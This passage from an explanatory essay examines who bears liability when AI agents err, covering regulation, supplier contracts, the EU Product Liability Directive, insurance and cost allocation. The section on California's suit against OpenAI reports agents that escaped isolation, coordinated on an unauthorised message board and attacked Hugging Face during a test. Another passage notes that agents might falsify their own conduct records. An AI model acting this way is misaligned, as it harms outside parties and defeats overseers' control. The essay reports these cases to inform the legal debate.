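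The answer probably depends on what happened after launch. Suppose the tool handles 200 cases a week and about ten go badly wrong. A manager who reads the complaints would soon see a pattern. If she stops the tool after two weeks, about 20 customers have suffered. If she doesn't look at the figures for a year, about 520 have. She made the same decision to launch the tool either way, but she took reasonable steps to stop the harm only in the first example.

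How well the old process worked also matters. If staff used to make serious mistakes in 8% of cases, the tool is an improvement, although its mistakes may harm different people. The manager can use this argument only if somebody measured the old error rate.

Managers have asked for clearer rules. HCR Law asks whether it is enough for a manager to understand a tool's general premise but not its more complex features. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* raises the case of a model that changes every week and contains parts the firm does not control. FD Capital sells services to finance directors and so has some commercial interest in raising such concerns, but the question is fair, because a manager's approval of last month's model does not necessarily cover this month's version.

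In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what assurance it expects from senior managers. The Mills Review, a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, recognised the problem but left the senior managers regime unchanged. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expected the FCA to clarify how the regime would apply to autonomous AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that in October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice covering governance and accountability, and that firms should expect more scrutiny.

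The lawyer David Rundle thought the examples revealed little about what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). A few days later, the FCA repeated that managers are responsible (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026), but it did not settle what they have to do.

Enforcement may settle how accountability is divided. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect action over problems the regulator has detected at more than 200 firms. Meanwhile, Parliament is simplifying the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. In July, Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) described a bill that would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements and forecast that it would become law by the end of the year.

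A sensible test would be whether the manager limited the harm an agent could do, rather than whether she predicted the particular mistake. The importer's director could not have foreseen that the agent would turn 8 into 28. But she could have made refrigerated transport the default for every medicine and required a person to approve any exception. That would have protected the antibiotic whether the agent misread a scan, invented a temperature or followed a planted instruction.

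Personal accountability works badly if the manager has no such powers. AIhub adds to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone that people near an automated system also prevent many failures by quietly correcting its mistakes, while the system gets the credit for being reliable. If a warehouse manager catches two wrong temperatures a month, the agent may look safe enough to run without a manager. The firm should record these corrections to assess the agent accurately and to protect the person making them.

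### Bringing suppliers into the regulation

Even a director who asks the right questions needs her suppliers to answer them. Reed and colleagues would keep the deploying firm mainly responsible but also hold developers and integrators responsible according to their knowledge, control, ability to prevent harm and contribution to the risk. Microsoft, a major AI supplier, funded the research, though the proposal would give suppliers more duties.

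Their mildest suggestion is for regulators to publish guidance on what information firms should get from suppliers. Suppliers would have no duty to provide it, but would find it harder to refuse when every customer asked for the same thing. The guidance would also help the importer, which didn't know to ask about scans.

Regulators can go further by requiring firms to obtain certain contract terms. The FCA already does this for outsourced computer services. A financial firm must ensure that its supplier discloses developments that could materially affect its work, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms.

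A medicines regulator could similarly allow agents to arrange transport only if the integrator discloses which documents it tested and reports known errors within, say, five days. The integrator would then need the same promise from the developer. This would probably work better than leaving each wholesaler to negotiate, because an integrator that refused could not sell to any wholesaler. But Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promises about agents' behaviour, since nobody can predict it well.

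A third possibility is to regulate the suppliers directly, as Britain's regime for critical suppliers to the financial sector may do. Reed and colleagues also suggest requiring the major AI companies to analyse the risks themselves, because regulators may lack the expertise. But a company that assesses its own model has an incentive to find it safe, so regulators would need independent testers to check at least some of the results.

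The DRCF paper divides the practical work similarly. In a passage quoted in ICAEW's *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026), it suggests that model providers might build ways to monitor agents and shut them down, system providers might adapt these to particular risks, and deployers might oversee the agents in use. The paper sets out possible roles and is not regulatory policy. *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, also finds no settled framework for dividing liability along the chain.

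American courts have begun to consider suppliers' liability for AI systems under existing law. In *Mobley v Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company whose software had screened applications for many employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling suggests that an integrator may be directly liable to affected people when its software does work its customers would otherwise do themselves, though it came at an early stage and did not find that Workday had discriminated.

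### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone furthest in making suppliers compensate injured people. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether sold on a disk or provided over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

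Under the Directive, the patient would have to show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The court can also consider how the product may change as it learns after sale.

The Directive deals directly with some of the problems of many hands:

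- If several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them.
- A company that makes a defective component can be liable as well as the one that makes the finished product, so the patient could probably claim against the developer as well as the integrator.
- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
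- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its connection to the harm, as long as the patient shows that this is likely.

Contract terms cannot remove these rights. The integrator's $18,000 liability cap might limit what the importer can recover from the integrator, but it does not limit what the patient can recover.

The patient's simplest claim is probably against the importer. The spoiled antibiotic is itself a product, and under the Directive a company that brings a defective product into the EU can be liable alongside its foreign manufacturer, so she may not need to sue a software company. The importer could then seek a contribution from the integrator and the developer under national law, but it would have to prove that the agent's software was defective too.

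Under the Directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but companies cannot. The importer cannot recover the $20,000 it spent on the antibiotic this way, and a pharmacy cannot recover lost sales. Most mistakes by agents that buy goods or move money cause this kind of business loss, so who bears it will still depend on contracts.

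A company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers may try to use this defence when an AI system behaves unpredictably. It would not help the developer in this example, which already knew about the misread numbers. EU countries can restrict the defence, so the same claim could succeed in one country and fail in another.

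Each country must also pass its own law to put the Directive into effect. If a country is late, a patient there generally cannot rely on the Directive to sue a private company. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products, although a substantial update may count as a new product. The importer's lawyers therefore need to check the national law and when each version of the software reached the market.

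### California's case against OpenAI

California is trying to hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did. In July 2026 the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

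California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). No court has ruled on this allegation. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

The case is simpler than the importer's in one respect, because OpenAI both developed the agents and ran the test. It had more knowledge and control than any company in the spoiled antibiotic example. A victory for California would therefore do little to settle how to divide a loss between a developer and an importer. But if the court decides that a developer should foresee agents escaping their limits, developers will find it harder to tell business customers that such behaviour was nobody's fault.

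### Making the AI system itself answer

Another proposal is to give the agent a legal identity. Hadfield and Koh point out that markets rely on people and companies being identifiable. A company has to register before it can sue or be sued, and AI agents have no equivalent. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to provide one.

The simpler way is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for everything it does. A supplier could then look up the importer's agent before accepting its order. Hadfield and Koh warn that this would go beyond existing law, which seldom makes people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control. Registration would establish who the patient should sue, but not how the importer shares the cost with its suppliers.

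The more radical option is to make the agent a legal person, as companies are. The agent could make contracts and appear in court under its own name, and it would need assets that a court could seize. Hadfield and Koh raise this as a possibility but do not recommend it. The advantage is that a supplier would know exactly which assets backed a promise and would not have to trace the agent's owner. Public records of past conduct could also help, since an agent that broke its contracts would find fewer partners, but Hadfield and Koh note that agents might be able to erase or falsify them.

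The main objection is that owners could use the agent to avoid liability. Suppose the importer puts $10,000 in its agent's account and the law lets victims claim only that money. The agent has a 20% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss. A safeguard costing $5,000 a year would halve that chance.

| | Loss to everyone | Cost to the importer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $20,000 | $2,000 |
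| Expected loss with the safeguard | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Saving from the safeguard | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The safeguard is well worth $5,000 to society, but the importer would save only $1,000 by buying it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. People take too little care when they can cause more damage than they can pay for. Penalising the agent itself does not solve the problem, because there is little reason to think that the threat of losing its account would make software behave better.

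The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, partly because it would let manufacturers escape responsibility, and the EU never adopted it. Defenders can reply that society already finds it useful to limit company owners' liability, but people run companies, and directors can face penalties personally. The importer can also already put its agent in a subsidiary, so legal personality would mainly make it easier to separate the agent's liabilities from its own, which courts and regulators already have reason to watch.

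### Compulsory insurance and what insurers exclude

Compulsory insurance would meet part of the objection by ensuring there was enough money to pay victims. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is one model. When an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer generally compensates the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

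The same arrangement would suit the patient, who would receive $80,000 without having to understand the software. The insurer would argue with the integrator and developer afterwards. An insurer with 300 importers as customers would be better at this than any one importer. It would see the same misread temperatures in several claims, could afford an expert and might refuse to cover a product until the integrator fixed it. Insurance would also improve the importer's incentives, provided that buying the $5,000 safeguard lowered its premium.

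Insurers have been moving partly in the other direction. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer can add one to a business's general liability policy to remove cover for some or all injury and damage arising from generative AI. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drawn up a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors' liability and professional mistakes. It refers to any actual or alleged use of AI, so it could leave both the importer and its director without cover.

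Insurers have good reason to be careful about covering AI agents. If thousands of firms use the same model, one bad update could produce claims from all of them at once, whereas insurers can cover thousands of lorries because the lorries seldom crash on the same day. Insurers also have few years of AI losses to calculate premiums from.

Some insurers sell special cover for AI instead. In 2025 the company Armilla began to offer policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. This helps if the system gradually gets worse, but it may not help a firm whose agent is usually as accurate as promised and makes one disastrous mistake. The importer therefore needs to check how the policy defines a failure. Its older policies may well cover the spoiled antibiotic if they don't mention AI, but it should get that confirmed in writing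 before it needs to claim.

A law requiring insurance today could therefore oblige firms to buy cover that few insurers will sell at a reasonable price. A more practical law would start with agents whose mistakes can injure people or empty other people's accounts, and would cap payouts at an amount insurers can bear.

### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply

The final cost of an injury to a patient has to be divided, regardless of who compensates the patient first. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place a loss on the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost. With an AI agent, that party can differ from case to case even when the software and the accident are the same.

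Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a misread temperature will cause the $100,000 loss. The expected loss is then $5,000 a year. If the importer does not know which details are unreliable, it has to check every figure in every document, which costs $12,000 a year. Checking only the temperatures costs $1,000. The integrator can build an automatic check for $20,000 a year, or $100 for each of its 200 customers. The developer can write a specific warning for $500.

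| Who knows that the model misreads scans | Best placed to prevent the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Developer | A $500 warning would let the others take cheap precautions; without it, the importer's checks would cost more than they save |
| The developer and the integrator | Integrator | The automatic check costs $100 per customer |
| All three, and the importer has switched off the integrator's check | Importer | It could turn the check back on or spend $1,000 on its own |

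A fixed rule, such as 50% for the importer and 25% for each supplier, would get all three cases wrong. The importer would pay $50,000 for a danger the developer had kept secret, and the developer would pay $25,000 even when it had given a clear warning that the importer ignored.

But legal responsibility should depend on what each company could have found out at a reasonable cost, as well as what it knew. Otherwise, a developer could protect itself by never testing its model on scans. Running a thousand poor scans through the model would cost a developer very little, while an importer might need years of deliveries to notice the same weakness. A duty to test and disclose would therefore often fall most heavily on the suppliers, even if the importer remains the first to answer to regulators and patients.

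The importer can write some of this into its contract now. It could accept the integrator's $18,000 cap for ordinary errors, but not when the integrator knew about a relevant weakness, or should have found it through agreed tests, and failed to disclose it. The integrator would then have a reason to demand the same clause from the developer, with which the importer usually has no contract. If the developer refuses, the integrator would have to carry the risk itself, charge for it or choose another model.
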